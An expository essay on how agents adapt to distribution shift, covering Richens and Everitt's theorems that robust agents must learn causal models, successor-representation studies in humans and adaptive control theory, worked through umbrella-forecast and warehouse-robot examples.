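| Number of decisions | One | Many, in sequence |
| Effect of the agent's actions | None on the variables that determine its utility | They change the state |
| What the agent sees | Some of the variables, and a description of the shift | The whole state, and the goal |
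| How its losses count | Expected utility lost | Share of the best chance of success lost |
| What one can recover | A causal model of the variables that influence the utility | The probability of each next state after each action |

Together, the two results are good evidence for the claim, but they don't prove it for any one kind of agent. The warehouse robot affects its surroundings, so the 2024 theorem doesn't cover it. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem could be extended to such agents, because the assumption that excludes them mainly simplifies the proofs.

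For agents that act over time, the gap in knowledge may also be smaller than the pump example suggests. Richens and colleagues accept that transition probabilities contain some causal information, such as what follows from the agent's own actions. How much they contain also depends on the length of each time step. If the robot recorded the pump and the floor every minute, and a leak took several minutes to wet the floor, the transition probabilities would show that the pump came first.

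The claim compares every possible shift with every possible goal, but examiners can try only some of each. So even if the claim is true, an easy domain shift can be a worse test than a hard new goal. For example, moving from A to the town where it rains on 12% of days requires no new knowledge, while betting on seven skids in 25 stops requires a fairly accurate estimate.

### The successor representation

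Psychologists have long used both new goals and new environments to study how animals plan. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated two maze tasks that go back to Edward Tolman's work with rats. In the latent learning task, the learner explores a maze without any reward, then finds out that a particular spot now has one. In the detour task, the learner already knows the shortest path to a reward when a barrier blocks that path. Both tasks test whether the learner chooses the new best route without further practice.

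A model-free learner stores only the total reward it expects from each place. It fails both tasks, because it has to travel from the start to the changed part of the maze before its stored values reflect the change. A model-based learner stores the result of each step and plans by combining steps, so it can adjust to either change once it knows what changed.

The *successor representation* is a way of storing knowledge that falls between these. *Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let r be the list of immediate rewards in each state, T the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's current policy, and γ the discount factor. The values of the states are then

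V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr,

where I is the identity matrix. Each row of M is for one starting state and gives the expected number of future visits to every state, with later visits counting for less. The value of a starting state is the number of expected visits to each state times the reward there, added up over all states.

If the rewards change, the agent can put the new r into the formula and immediately get the right values for its current policy. If the transitions change, M is out of date. The agent corrects a row only when it revisits that row's state, so the rows for earlier states stay wrong until then.

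Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people learn this way in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) describes the design. Participants first learned two sequences of three images, numbered here as 1→3→5 and 2→4→6, with a different reward at the end of each. They then saw only the later parts, starting from images 3 and 4. In one condition, the two rewards had changed places. In the other, the final images had changed places but kept their rewards, so 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5. At the end, participants chose whether they preferred to start from image 1 or 2, neither of which they had seen since the change.

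Suppose the rewards are 10 and 1, with no discounting. The table gives the rewards that each kind of learner expects after starting at 1 and at 2.

| Learner | Before any change | After the rewards change | After the transitions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |
| Model-free | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Successor representation | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
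| Model-based | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

The participants did well above chance in both conditions, so they weren't relying only on stored values. But they fell substantially short of perfect, and they did better when the rewards changed than when the transitions did, by a small but statistically significant margin. A simple mixture of model-based and model-free learning doesn't easily explain this difference, since each treats the two changes alike. Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine model-based planning with a successor representation.

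Giallanza and colleagues offered another possible explanation for the effect, using a neural network that stores individual episodes and recalls the ones that best match the current stimulus and context.

### When a new reward is also hard to use

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version, run online with 520 people who drink alcohol. Half were high-risk drinkers, because the researchers wanted to know whether a successor representation could explain some of the habits involved in addiction. Participants moved through either a virtual apartment, where they collected hidden cash, or a virtual bar, where they collected drinks.

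Each environment had ten states and four paths through them. Participants had 24 trials to learn the best path from the start. They then had nine trials that began partway along a path, in which they could discover that something had changed. Finally, they had five test trials from the start, and the researchers measured how often they abandoned the old best path.

Four kinds of change altered which path was best:

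| Name of the change | What happened | Should a successor representation cope? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A large reward replaced a small one | Yes |
| Goal state | A large reward appeared on the way to a small one, where there had been none | Yes |
| Policy | A large reward appeared in a place off the paths to any old reward | No |
| Transition | The third-stage states led to different fourth-stage states | No |

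The policy change counts against the idea that new goals are the easier test, because it alters only the rewards, yet a person relying on a successor representation should fail to adapt to it. Once they have settled on the best path, they rarely visit the place where the new reward appears. If their expected number of visits there is 0.02, a reward of €45 adds only 90 cents to the value of the starting state, and they will keep preferring a path that reliably earns €15.

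Standard model-based learning, standard model-free learning and a mixture of the two all failed to explain the participants' choices. Musial and colleagues think people probably used something like a successor representation based on random movement rather than on following the best path. Someone who moves at random sometimes visits every part of the environment, so this representation would make it easier to account for rewards in unfamiliar places. But the researchers couldn't rule out a model-based learner that updates its knowledge of rewards faster than its knowledge of transitions.

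High-risk drinkers did not use the strategy more than low-risk drinkers. Both groups seemed to use it less in the bar, where they relied more on inflexible, model-free learning. The environments had the same structure in the bar and the apartment, so a person's score on such a test can depend partly on the setting.

A learner is also hard to identify from its pattern of successes. In Musial and colleagues' simulations, the successor representation produced the expected pattern only when it discounted the future heavily. With weak discounting, it failed after all four changes. The researchers also excluded anyone who didn't favor the best path by the end of the learning phase, so the results describe people who had learned the original environment fairly well.

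A successor representation can fail even though it contains the relevant information about the old environment. For γ between 0 and 1, M is the inverse of I − γT, so M and γ determine every transition probability under the agent's policy. In the image task, the learner also sees the new transitions. It still fails because it stores its knowledge in a form that doesn't pass a local change back to earlier states. The theorems about goals and domains concern what one could reconstruct from an agent's policies, and Richens and colleagues state that theirs doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan.

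Musial and colleagues point out that standard tests of habit mostly change rewards in ways a successor representation can handle, so a person who relies on that representation looks like a planner. An examiner who only moved the warehouse robot's parcels along its usual route could mistake it for a planner in the same way. Blocking a corridor would show whether the robot was planning, but so might leaving a parcel in an aisle it rarely visits.

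## Whether the best policy has to change

Blocking a corridor tests the warehouse robot only if its best route uses that corridor. If not, the robot can deliver every parcel on time without knowing about the block. Richens and Everitt face the same problem in their theorem, because an agent that never has to change its policy may succeed without knowing anything about its environment. They exclude such cases by assuming domain dependence, which means that some change in the environment distribution changes the optimal policy.

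### The condition and what follows from it

Richens and Everitt state the condition for two distributions, P and P′, over the chance variables, which are the parts of the world that the agent does not choose. There must be at least one pair such that

π* = argmax_π E_P[U] implies π* ≠ argmax_π E_P′[U].

In words, no policy is optimal under both P and P′. Towns A and C meet this condition because the only optimal policy in A is to follow the forecast, and the only one in C is to reverse it.

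Richens and Everitt call a task *domain independent* if a single policy is optimal under every distribution. Someone with that policy could act optimally in any town without knowing how often it rains or how good the forecaster is, so an observer could infer neither from the person's success. The proof of the theorem also depends on the task not being domain independent. It mixes two domains in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's decision switches, which requires two domains with different best decisions.

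A lemma lists three consequences of domain dependence. In the table, D is the decision and c is a complete state of the chance variables. Pa_D is what the agent observes, Anc_U is everything that influences the utility, and Pa_U is everything that influences it directly.

| Part | Formal statement | An umbrella problem that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | No d maximizes U(d, c) for every c | Carrying the umbrella has no penalty |
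| (ii) | Pa_D ⊆ Anc_U, and the proof rules out equality | The person sees everything that affects the cost |
| (iii) | D ∈ Pa_U | The umbrella is weightless and full of holes |

Part (i) holds because an action that is best in every state is also best on average, whatever the probabilities of the states. If carrying the umbrella had no penalty, then on both wet and dry days it would be at least as good as leaving it at home, so "always carry" would be optimal in every town. This assumes that the decision does not influence the weather. If it did, the two actions would lead to different mixtures of wet and dry days.

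For part (ii), suppose the agent sees everything that influences its utility. It can then work out the best action from the utility function alone, because nothing that affects its utility is uncertain. The same policy is therefore optimal whatever the probabilities are.

Part (iii) holds because, if the decision had no influence on the utility, every policy would do equally well and so be optimal everywhere. The theorem also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the utility through the environment, so the influence must be direct.

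The converse of the lemma is false. Suppose the person can see from the window whether it is raining, but can't see the low-pressure system that brings the rain. No action is best in both wet and dry weather, the unseen low-pressure system influences the cost, and the decision influences the cost directly. All three parts of the lemma's conclusion hold, but the task is still domain independent, because carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains is best whatever the chance of rain.

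### A universal policy need not be a constant one

The window example also shows that the best policy can vary its actions even without domain dependence, contrary to a common gloss. "Carry when it rains" is the best rule in every town, but it gives different actions on wet and dry days, so the person who follows it still has to look out of the window each morning. Its daily loss is 0.2 in A and 1.2 in B, less than that of either constant policy.

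Part (i) excludes only the special case in which one constant action is best everywhere. This matters to an examiner because an agent can respond sensibly to everything it sees while following a policy that remains at least as good as any other under every domain shift.

If someone closes the shutters, the best policy depends on the town again. The person should always carry an umbrella where it rains on more than 20% of days and never where it rains on fewer. Richens and Everitt count hiding an observation as a kind of shift, so they can make this task demanding without changing the weather.

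A change in something the agent has never been able to see can also change the best policy. Suppose the city puts a roof over half of the person's walk to work, which halves the penalty for getting wet to 5 but leaves the weather and the forecasts unchanged. The threshold for carrying the umbrella rises from 20% to 40%. In A, the chance of rain is only 31% even after a forecast of "rain", so the person should now leave the umbrella at home every day.

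### Some shift, but perhaps none in the test

Domain dependence is a claim about all possible distributions, but a benchmark contains only a few, and the same policy may be optimal in all of them. If a forecaster is right 80% of the time, for example, following the forecast is optimal wherever it rains on 5.9% to 50% of days. An examiner could choose twenty towns within that range, some with eight times as many rainy days as others, and a person who followed the forecast would have no regret in any of them.

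The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to whether it tests adaptation. Going from 6% to 49% rain does not change the best policy, but going from 49% to 51% does. Ignoring the second shift also does almost no harm, since someone who keeps following the forecast at 51% has a regret of only 0.032 a day.

Friedl and colleagues' example of a jammed wind gauge has a similar threshold. Their robustly capable system accounts for the gauge being stuck on "no wind", so it can answer from how often the wind usually blows. If the wind blows on 70% of days, the system's best answer changes to "wind". But if the wind blows on 30% of days and the system has no other measurements, "no wind" is still the best answer, and a system that accounts for the fault gives the same answer as one that doesn't.

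Comparing domains two at a time can also mislead, because every pair can share a best action even when no action is best in all of them. Suppose three equally long corridors lead to the loading bay, and the robot has to choose one before it can see whether it is clear. A fallen rack blocks the left corridor in the first domain, the middle one in the second, and the right one in the third. The robot can go right in the first two domains, left in the last two, and through the middle in the first and third, but no corridor is open in all three.

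A robot that always takes the same corridor could pass a test that used only two of these domains. Richens and Everitt's condition also compares distributions in pairs, but it covers this case because it allows mixtures. If the rack blocks the left corridor on half the days and the middle one on the other half, going right is the only choice that always works, so this mixture has no best action in common with the third domain.

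### The value of knowing the domain

Domain dependence is a yes-or-no condition, but an examiner also needs to know how much an agent could gain by adapting. The *value of knowing the domain* measures this as

V = Σ w_i · max_π U_i(π) − max_π Σ w_i · U_i(π).

Here w_i is the probability of domain i and U_i(π) is the expected utility of policy π there. The first term is the average utility of an agent that always uses the best policy for its domain. The second is the highest average utility an agent can get by using one policy in every domain. Decision analysts call the difference the expected value of perfect information.

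With costs instead of utilities, the calculation is the best fixed policy's average cost minus the informed agent's average cost. The table shows this difference for pairs of equally likely towns.

| Towns | Best fixed policy | Its average cost | Average cost if informed | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Never carry | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| A and B | Follow the forecast | 1.52 | 1.36 | 0.16 |
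| B and C | Always carry | 2.00 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| A and the town with 12% rain | Follow the forecast | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The value is also the lowest average regret of any fixed policy. It is zero exactly when one policy is optimal in every domain with positive probability. In the corridor example, if the penalty for a late delivery is 1, the value is zero for any two of the domains and 1/3 for all three.

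The value also depends on how often each domain comes up. Let w be the probability of B in a test that uses only A and B. For w up to 0.8, the best fixed policy is to follow the forecast, and the value is 0.32w. Above 0.8, always carrying is better, and the value falls as 1.28(1 − w). The maximum is 0.256, at w = 0.8. If a test almost always uses the same town, an agent gains little by adapting, even if the other town is very different.

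A small difference in average cost takes a long time to detect. In B, following the forecast costs an average of 0.32 more per day than always carrying, but the daily cost of following it has a standard deviation of about 3. An examiner who looked only at the costs would need about 350 days before the difference was twice its standard error.

Some researchers divide the two averages instead of subtracting them. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) uses an *optimality ratio*, a policy's average value divided by the average value of the optimal policy for each context (roughly, each domain). The paper uses the ratio because the difference depends on the scale of the rewards. If every penalty in the umbrella problem doubled, the difference of 0.28 for A and C would become 0.56, while the ratio of the two average penalties would stay at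 0.72.

But the ratio depends on where zero is set. If the person also pays 8 a day for the bus, the ratio rises to 8.72/9, or 97%, although the fare has nothing to do with umbrellas. Richens and Everitt rescale utility in their proofs so that the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. On that scale, the value of knowing is 0.028, and neither adding the bus fare nor doubling the penalties changes it.

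The 2023 paper also uses the ratio to show when an agent can do without context. Suppose the context determines where a target is, and an agent that doesn't know the context has to visit the possible places one after another. With five equally likely places ten steps apart, and a reward that shrinks by a tenth with each step of delay, the agent gets about 31% of the reward an informed agent would get. If the target areas overlap, though, the agent can take the same route in every context, straight to the overlap. If this takes at most two extra steps, it gets at least 81%, even though there are just as many contexts.

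### The best fixed controller

Control engineers considered what adaptation adds long before machine learning researchers did. In the encyclopaedia article *Adaptive Control Theory* (1969), Brian Gaines describes a designer choosing from a set of controllers, the devices that steer a machine or process. If one performs well enough in all conditions, the designer uses it. An adaptive controller is necessary only when no single controller is good enough everywhere but each condition has at least one that is. It then automatically chooses a suitable controller for each condition, which the designer would otherwise do by hand.

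Gaines divides an adaptive controller's interaction with its surroundings into "tasks", each of which specifies the machine, its starting point and a standard of satisfactory performance. A controller is *compatibly adaptive* to a set of tasks if it can always become satisfactory at any of them, after any sequence of them. It is *jointly adapted* if it is already satisfactory at all of them without adjusting. Gaines noticed that a controller could trivially meet the first definition by meeting the second, in which case it is "just a very good, but static, controller".

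His article reports that in 1959 a researcher named Martens suggested a remedy, choosing two tasks that no controller could be jointly adapted to. Town A and town C are such a pair for people without a memory, but only if the standard is strict enough. If the standard is an average cost of at most 1 a day, never carrying an umbrella meets it in both towns. If the limit is lowered to 0.9, no single policy that works without a memory meets it in both.

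Gaines also gives a mechanical version of the move to town C. A simple servo is a motor that corrects its own position. If someone reverses the sign of its input, its corrections go the wrong way and it starts to oscillate. A person doing the same tracking task switches direction in less than half a second. The shift is demanding even though only a sign has changed, because no fixed rule of the servo's kind works with both signs.

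In *Issues on Robust Adaptive Feedback Control*, Athans, Fekri and Pascoal (2005) turned the comparison into a design procedure. The engineer first builds the best non-adaptive controller for the whole range of uncertain conditions, such as the possible values of a spring's stiffness. Its performance is a lower bound that any adaptive design has to beat. The engineer then works out how well a controller could perform at each of many individual values if that value were known exactly. This gives an upper bound, and the gap between the two bounds shows how much adaptation could improve performance.

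The engineer can then decide how much of the gap is worth closing. For example, they might require the adaptive system to reach 75% of the upper bound at every value. A stricter requirement usually means dividing the range of conditions into more pieces, each with its own controller, which makes the system more complicated. If the gap is small, the best fixed controller may be the better choice.

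Athans and colleagues describe an adaptive system as one whose goals require more complexity than the best fixed controller has. In the journal version, *Issues, Progress and New Results in Robust Adaptive Control*, Fekri, Athans and Pascoal (2006) write "better performance and greater complexity". Adding performance is useful because complexity alone is easy to achieve.

Their gap resembles the value of knowing the domain, but their fixed controller has to guarantee its performance over the whole range, while the formula for V uses averages. For towns A and B, the fixed policy with the best worst case is always to carry the umbrella. Someone who knows which town they are in does better than this policy by 1.28 in A and by nothing in B, an average of 0.64. Their advantage over the fixed policy that does best on average is only 0.16. Choosing the more cautious baseline therefore quadruples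 the gain in this example, so anyone who reports a gain from adaptation needs to state which fixed policy they compared it with.

### Which policies count as fixed?

The value of knowing the domain also depends on which policies the agent could use without knowing it. Over 100 days in A or C, someone who sees only today's forecast loses 28 by not knowing the town, while Cara, who keeps a running count of correct forecasts, loses at most about 1.27. When an agent can use a rule like hers, being told the domain is worth very little per day. The joint belief in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* allows more general rules of this kind.

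Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) discuss the same issue in reinforcement learning in *Contextualize Me*. They built test environments in which an examiner can vary features such as gravity, the mass of an object, or whether a robot stands on grass, concrete or ice. They argue that an agent needs information about the context to behave optimally across such contexts. For example, a robot with stiff joints has to apply more torque, and its joints may slowly get stiffer if nobody maintains them.

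An agent needs a separate description of its context when the contexts call for different policies and its observations don't reveal which context it is in. But as Benjamins and colleagues point out, an agent's past experience can act as context. Programs that play Atari games often receive several recent frames at once, and a ball's position in successive frames shows how it moves. An agent with several frames may therefore not need a separate description of the ball's speed, which an agent with only one frame would need.

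Fekri and colleagues describe an aircraft controller that measures the pressure of the oncoming air and uses it to choose among stored settings, a method called gain scheduling. Engineers usually reserve the term "adaptive" for controllers that have to infer the right setting from the machine's behavior. Seen from outside, both kinds of controller change their settings as conditions change, and both can be written as a single rule that maps inputs to actions.

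Gaines accepted that this makes the term "adaptive" partly arbitrary. Even a servo would count as adaptive if "a policy" meant holding one fixed voltage, because a servo keeps changing its voltage. He expected that the controllers called adaptive in his day would later be seen as ordinary control policies. An examiner can still give a definite answer by fixing the list of policies before calculating the value of knowing for that list. If the list includes policies with memory, a positive value means that even the best learner loses some performance while it finds out which domain it is in.

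### When the ideal predictor stays the same

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between input and target, P(Y | X), stays the same. The ideal prediction for each input is therefore the same as before, and a learner that already makes these predictions doesn't need to change. But the best policy can still change if the model is too limited to make the ideal prediction for every input.

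A learner that can't represent the ideal predictor may still have to change the predictor it uses when the inputs shift, even if the true relationship stays the same. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², and a program can only fit straight lines. With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, its best line is y = x − 1/6. With inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, its best line is y = 3x − 13/6. If it keeps the first line after the inputs move to the second range, its mean squared error is 1.34, compared with 0.006 for the second line. A program that could fit curves would have learned y = x² from the start and made no errors in either range.

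If the inputs are equally likely to come from either range, the value of knowing which one is zero for the program that fits curves and 1/12 for the one that fits lines. Both programs face the same shift, so whether a covariate shift tests adaptation depends on the learner as well as the data.

Richens and Everitt use the term "covariate shift" more loosely. Their example is an intervention on the features in a problem where the labels cause the features, as rain causes the forecast. Such an intervention usually changes P(Y | X) too, as the reversed forecasts in town C do.

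Researchers who study data streams, such as credit card transactions, similarly distinguish *real concept drift*, where P(Y | X) changes, from *virtual drift*, where only P(X) changes. In the umbrella problem, the best policy can stay the same under real drift and can change under virtual drift. The table gives the best policy after each of four changes from town A, for a person who sees the forecast and for one who never does.

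| Change from town A | Kind of drift | Best policy with the forecast | Best policy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Follow it | Never carry |
| "Rain" forecasts rise to 70% of days but mean what they did before | Virtual | Follow it | Always carry |
| The forecaster improves from 80% to 90% | Real | Follow it | Never carry |
| Town C | Real | Reverse it | Never carry |
| Town B | Real | Always carry | Always carry |

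The virtual drift changes the best policy only for the person without a forecast, because the overall chance of rain passes the 20% threshold once "rain" forecasts make up more than 62% of days. The move to C changes the best policy only for the person who uses the forecast. The better forecaster is a real drift that changes neither person's policy, because the chance of rain after each forecast stays on the same side of the threshold.

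Some changes don't affect the task at all, such as a new town where the buses are blue. In 2021, Terrance Boult and colleagues proposed a general framework for novelty that distinguishes between how much something differs from an agent's past experience and how much it affects the agent's performance. An agent that reports every blue bus may be good at detecting novelty, but this doesn't help it stay dry. The same agent might not notice the roof over half of the walk, even if the roof makes its old policy a bad one.

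### The case for shifts that leave the best policy alone

An examiner may have reason to keep a domain in which the old policy is still the best, because the agent may have learned a different policy that happened to do as well in the domain where it trained.

Suppose the person's neighbor in A always follows the forecast. "Follow the forecast" and "do what the neighbor does" produce the same actions and cost, so nobody watching in A could tell which rule the person uses. The person then moves to the town with 12% rain, where the new neighbor carries an umbrella on a random half of days. Following the forecast is still optimal, so the value of knowing the town is zero. But someone who copies the neighbor has a daily cost of 1.60, when 0.78 was possible. That regret of 0.82 is more than twice the regret of someone who keeps A's policy in B, which is 0.32.

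The network that learned to recognize cows by their grassy background makes the same kind of mistake. An ideal classifier would give the same answer whether the cow was on grass or on a beach. The beach photograph is still a useful test because the network's rule fails on it, after matching the ideal rule on nearly all the training photographs. Exact ties such as the one between the neighbor and the forecast are rare, and Richens and Everitt prove that almost all tasks of the kind they study have a single optimal policy in any given domain. But a rule that is only slightly worse in training can be much worse elsewhere, and a learner with limited data may not detect the slight difference in training.

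An agent can also fail by changing its policy when it should have kept the old one. Someone who hears that the new town is wetter than A and starts carrying an umbrella every day has a regret of 1.22 there. A test made up only of shifts that require a new policy would never detect this failure and could even reward it. If forecasts were reversed in every test town, a person could pass by reversing the forecast after every move, without checking anything about the town.

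The table compares the regret of four people in two new towns where the neighbor carries an umbrella at random. All four have learned to do well in A, where the neighbor follows the forecast.

| Person | Town with 12% rain | Town C |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the forecast | 0 | 1.56 |
| Copies the neighbor | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Reverses the forecast after any move | 1.63 | 0 |
| Uses the best policy for the town | 0 | 0 |

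Someone who never adapts would pass a test in the first town alone, and someone who overreacts would pass a test in C alone. Only the last person has no regret in either town, so a test of adaptation needs both kinds of shift. The examiner should also report the two results separately. Averaged over both towns, someone who copies the neighbor has a regret of 0.80, and someone who always follows the forecast has a regret of 0.78. These scores are almost the same, but the first person relies on a cue that means nothing outside A, while the second has learned the right rule for A and only needs to find out when it stops working.

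## What success under domain shift shows about an agent's knowledge

To do as well as the last of those four people, someone would only need a card listing a policy for each of the two towns. But suppose the card listed the best policy after every possible change to town A's weather and forecasts. A stranger could work out from it how often it rains in A, how good the forecaster is, and whether the weather affects the forecast or the other way round. Richens and Everitt proved three theorems about agents whose policies are as complete as this card, or nearly so.

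### The three theorems

In the theorems, the agent is a policy oracle, which receives a description of a shift and returns a policy. The theorems cover tasks that satisfy domain dependence and are *unmediated*, meaning that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the utility.

The first theorem concerns an agent that returns an optimal policy after every mixture of local interventions. For almost all tasks, an observer who knows only these policies, the list of variables and the utility function can work out the causal graph of everything that directly or indirectly influences the utility, along with all the probabilities in it.

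The second theorem allows for mistakes by the agent. If its regret is at most δ after every shift, the observer can recover an approximate model. The error in each probability is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

The third theorem goes in the other direction. Someone with an accurate causal model can calculate the expected utility of each decision after any shift and choose the best. They can do the same for any other goal that depends on the variables in the model. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error. For example, a person who has no forecast and whose estimate of the chance of rain is off by 0.02 never loses more than 0.2 a day. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* uses the same idea to evaluate policies for agents that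 act over many steps.

Together, the second and third theorems show that an approximate causal model is both necessary and sufficient for low regret under these shifts. The necessity is surprising because Richens and Everitt assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained. Earlier work on transferring causal knowledge between settings required the agent's starting assumptions to take the form of a causal graph, which left open whether a neural network could manage without one.

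### Reading the chance of rain off a decision

The umbrella problem without a forecast shows how the proof works. An observer wants to learn how often it rains in town A from the choices of a person who knows the town well. The observer describes a set of new conditions. On a share q of days, chosen at random, the weather is as usual and the chance of rain is p. On the other days, an outside cause forces rain.

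The overall chance of rain is qp + (1 − q). Carrying the umbrella costs 2, and leaving it at home costs 10 times the chance of rain. The two are equal when

q = 0.8/(1 − p).

When q is 0, it always rains, and the person carries the umbrella. When q is 1, the weather is as usual, and they leave it at home. If they switch at q = 0.889, then p must be 1 − 0.8/0.889 = 0.1.

Richens and Everitt's algorithm finds the switching point by drawing values of q at random and counting how often the person carries the umbrella. With 1,000 draws, the estimate of p would typically be off by about 0.01. An observer who kept halving the range of possible values could estimate p to within 0.001 in about ten questions.

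The proof uses domain dependence to guarantee a switching point. Since no decision is best in every state of the world, the observer can always use the utility function to find a state where the person's decision under the conditions of interest is not the best one, and mix that state in. In town B, where the person already carries the umbrella, the observer would mix in forced dry days instead, and the switch would come at q = 0.2/p, or one third.

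A person who sometimes makes mistakes may switch early or late. An observer who sees a switch at 0.889 and knows that the regret is never more than δ can conclude that p is within 0.1125δ of 0.1. If δ is 0.1, the chance of rain is between 8.9% and 11.1%, and if δ is 0.5, it is between 4.4% and 15.6%. A person with a regret of up to 1 could carry the umbrella in every mixture and never switch. The observer would then learn only that it rains on at least 10% of days.

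The same method works for the forecast, even though the forecast affects the cost only through the person's decision. Suppose an outside cause forces rain on a share q of days while the forecaster works as usual. On the other days, the cause forces dry weather and sets the display to "rain". The observer asks what the person does after a forecast of "rain". If the forecaster is right on a share a of rainy days, the person should carry the umbrella once q is above 1/(4a + 1). If the person starts carrying it at q = 0.238, a is 80%, as in town A. If they start at q = 0.556, a is 20%, as in town C.

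### How switching points reveal causes

Richens and Everitt's simplified proof has two yes-or-no variables that the agent can't see, both of which affect its utility. For example, the warehouse robot's records could mean either that the pump leaks onto the floor or that water on the floor switches on the pump.

Suppose the robot has to choose its speed each morning before it can see the pump or the floor. The penalty for driving slowly is 3. The penalty for driving fast is 10 if the floor is wet, plus 2 if the pump is on, because the pump's hose then lies across the aisle.

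The observer forces the pump off. If the pump was leaking, the floor is now wet on 20% of days, so driving fast has an average loss of 2 and is the better choice. The observer then mixes in days with a wet floor and the pump running, when driving fast has a loss of 12. If q is the share of days with the pump forced off, the average loss from driving fast is 2q + 12(1 − q), which equals 3 at q = 0.9.

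If water was switching on the pump, the floor is still wet on half the days. Driving fast carries a penalty of 5, so the robot drives slowly. The observer mixes in days with a dry floor and the pump off, when driving fast carries no penalty. The robot switches to driving fast at q = 3/5. The table gives the switching points for all four interventions and the probability the observer can infer from each.

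| The observer forces | Switch if the pump wets the floor | Switch if the floor starts the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Pump off | 0.900 (floor wet on 20% of days) | 0.600 (floor wet on 50%) |
| Pump on | 0.300 (floor wet on 80%) | 0.429 (floor wet on 50%) |
| Floor dry | 0.818 (pump on for 50% of days) | 0.776 (pump on for 20%) |
| Floor wet | 0.273 (pump on for 50%) | 0.259 (pump on for 80%) |

In the middle column, forcing the pump on or off changes how often the floor is wet, but forcing the floor wet or dry doesn't affect the pump. So the arrow must run from the pump to the floor. In the last column, the arrow runs from the floor to the pump.

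With more variables, the proof works backwards from the utility. The observer first finds the probabilities for the variables that affect the utility directly, then uses them to find the probabilities for the causes of those variables, and so on. At each step, the observer forces the variables off the path to fixed values, so that only one probability is unknown.

Regret makes weak causes hard to detect. If the leaking pump changes the chance of a wet floor from 20% to 80%, and the robot switches at the points in the table, an observer can be sure of the arrow from the pump to the wet floor as long as the robot's regret is below 1.35. If the pump changed the chance only from 49% to 51%, the regret would have to be below 0.05.

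The theorems also limit what any learning method can achieve. If a method could use the warehouse's old records to produce a robot with low regret after every shift, we could work out from the robot's policies which way the arrow runs. But the records don't contain that information, so no such method exists. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden in the learning problem. To solve it, the learner needs either extra assumptions or data from changed conditions, such as a record of the floor on days when someone disconnected the pump.

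### What "almost all" leaves out

A task of this kind is defined by a list of numbers giving its probabilities and utilities. The tasks for which the theorems fail take up zero volume in the space of all such lists, so a task drawn at random from a smooth distribution over that space has zero probability of being one of them.

Richens and Everitt give an example in which a variable X sets the variance of another variable, Y, whose mean is always zero. The utility is D + Y, where D is the decision. Changing X makes the utility more or less variable but doesn't affect its average, so the agent's policy reveals nothing about X. (The largest available D is always best here, so the example also fails domain dependence.)

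An example with a bus fare that varies from day to day can satisfy domain dependence. The fare adds the same amount to the person's costs whether or not they carry an umbrella, so they could have perfect policies for every shift without knowing anything about fares. But if the driver charged wet passengers 1% more, the fare would affect the decision slightly, and the theorem would apply.

Additive costs are common in practice, so "almost all" in the mathematical sense can leave out many ordinary tasks. This doesn't weaken the theorems much, since the agent can remain ignorant only of things that don't affect its choice.

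### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tested the two-variable procedure on 1,000 tasks, each with randomly generated utilities, probabilities and direction of causation. The simulated agent chose the better decision unless the worse one was within the regret bound, when it picked between them at random.

The researchers expressed the regret bound as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift. At a bound of 30%, the procedure found the right direction in about 90% of tasks, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Errors in the graph and in the probabilities both grew with the regret bound, but apparently less than proportionally. In a few cases, sampling error produced an impossible probability, below 0 or above 1, and the researchers replaced the result with a random guess.

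This is good evidence that one can extract causal structure from quite imperfect agents. But the researchers calculated the agent's decisions from the true model, so the result isn't evidence that a system trained on data would acquire that structure.

### Agents whose actions change the environment

Most robots face *mediated* tasks, in which their actions change the conditions they must then deal with. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that in these tasks too, agents that can adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model.

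Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), sets out a version of the procedure. This version requires an agent that is optimal after every mixture of local interventions. The observer must know the utility function and the full list of variables, which must include every common cause. The observer must also know what the agent sees, what its decision directly affects, what else affects those things, and with what probabilities. The procedure doesn't recover the immediate effects of the agent's own actions, because the observer has to supply them.

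In a worked example, an agent earns 1 if its decision matches a variable A, and 0 otherwise. The decision also affects a variable B, and the observer wants to know whether B affects A. The observer forces B to be 0 in every case and forces A to be 1 in some of them. The agent switches its decision when q, the share of cases where A is not forced, is 5/7. At that point A must be equally likely to be 0 or 1 across all cases, so when B is 0 and A is not forced, the chance that A is 0 is 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7. Repeating the procedure with B forced to be 1 gives a chance of 0.1, so B affects A.

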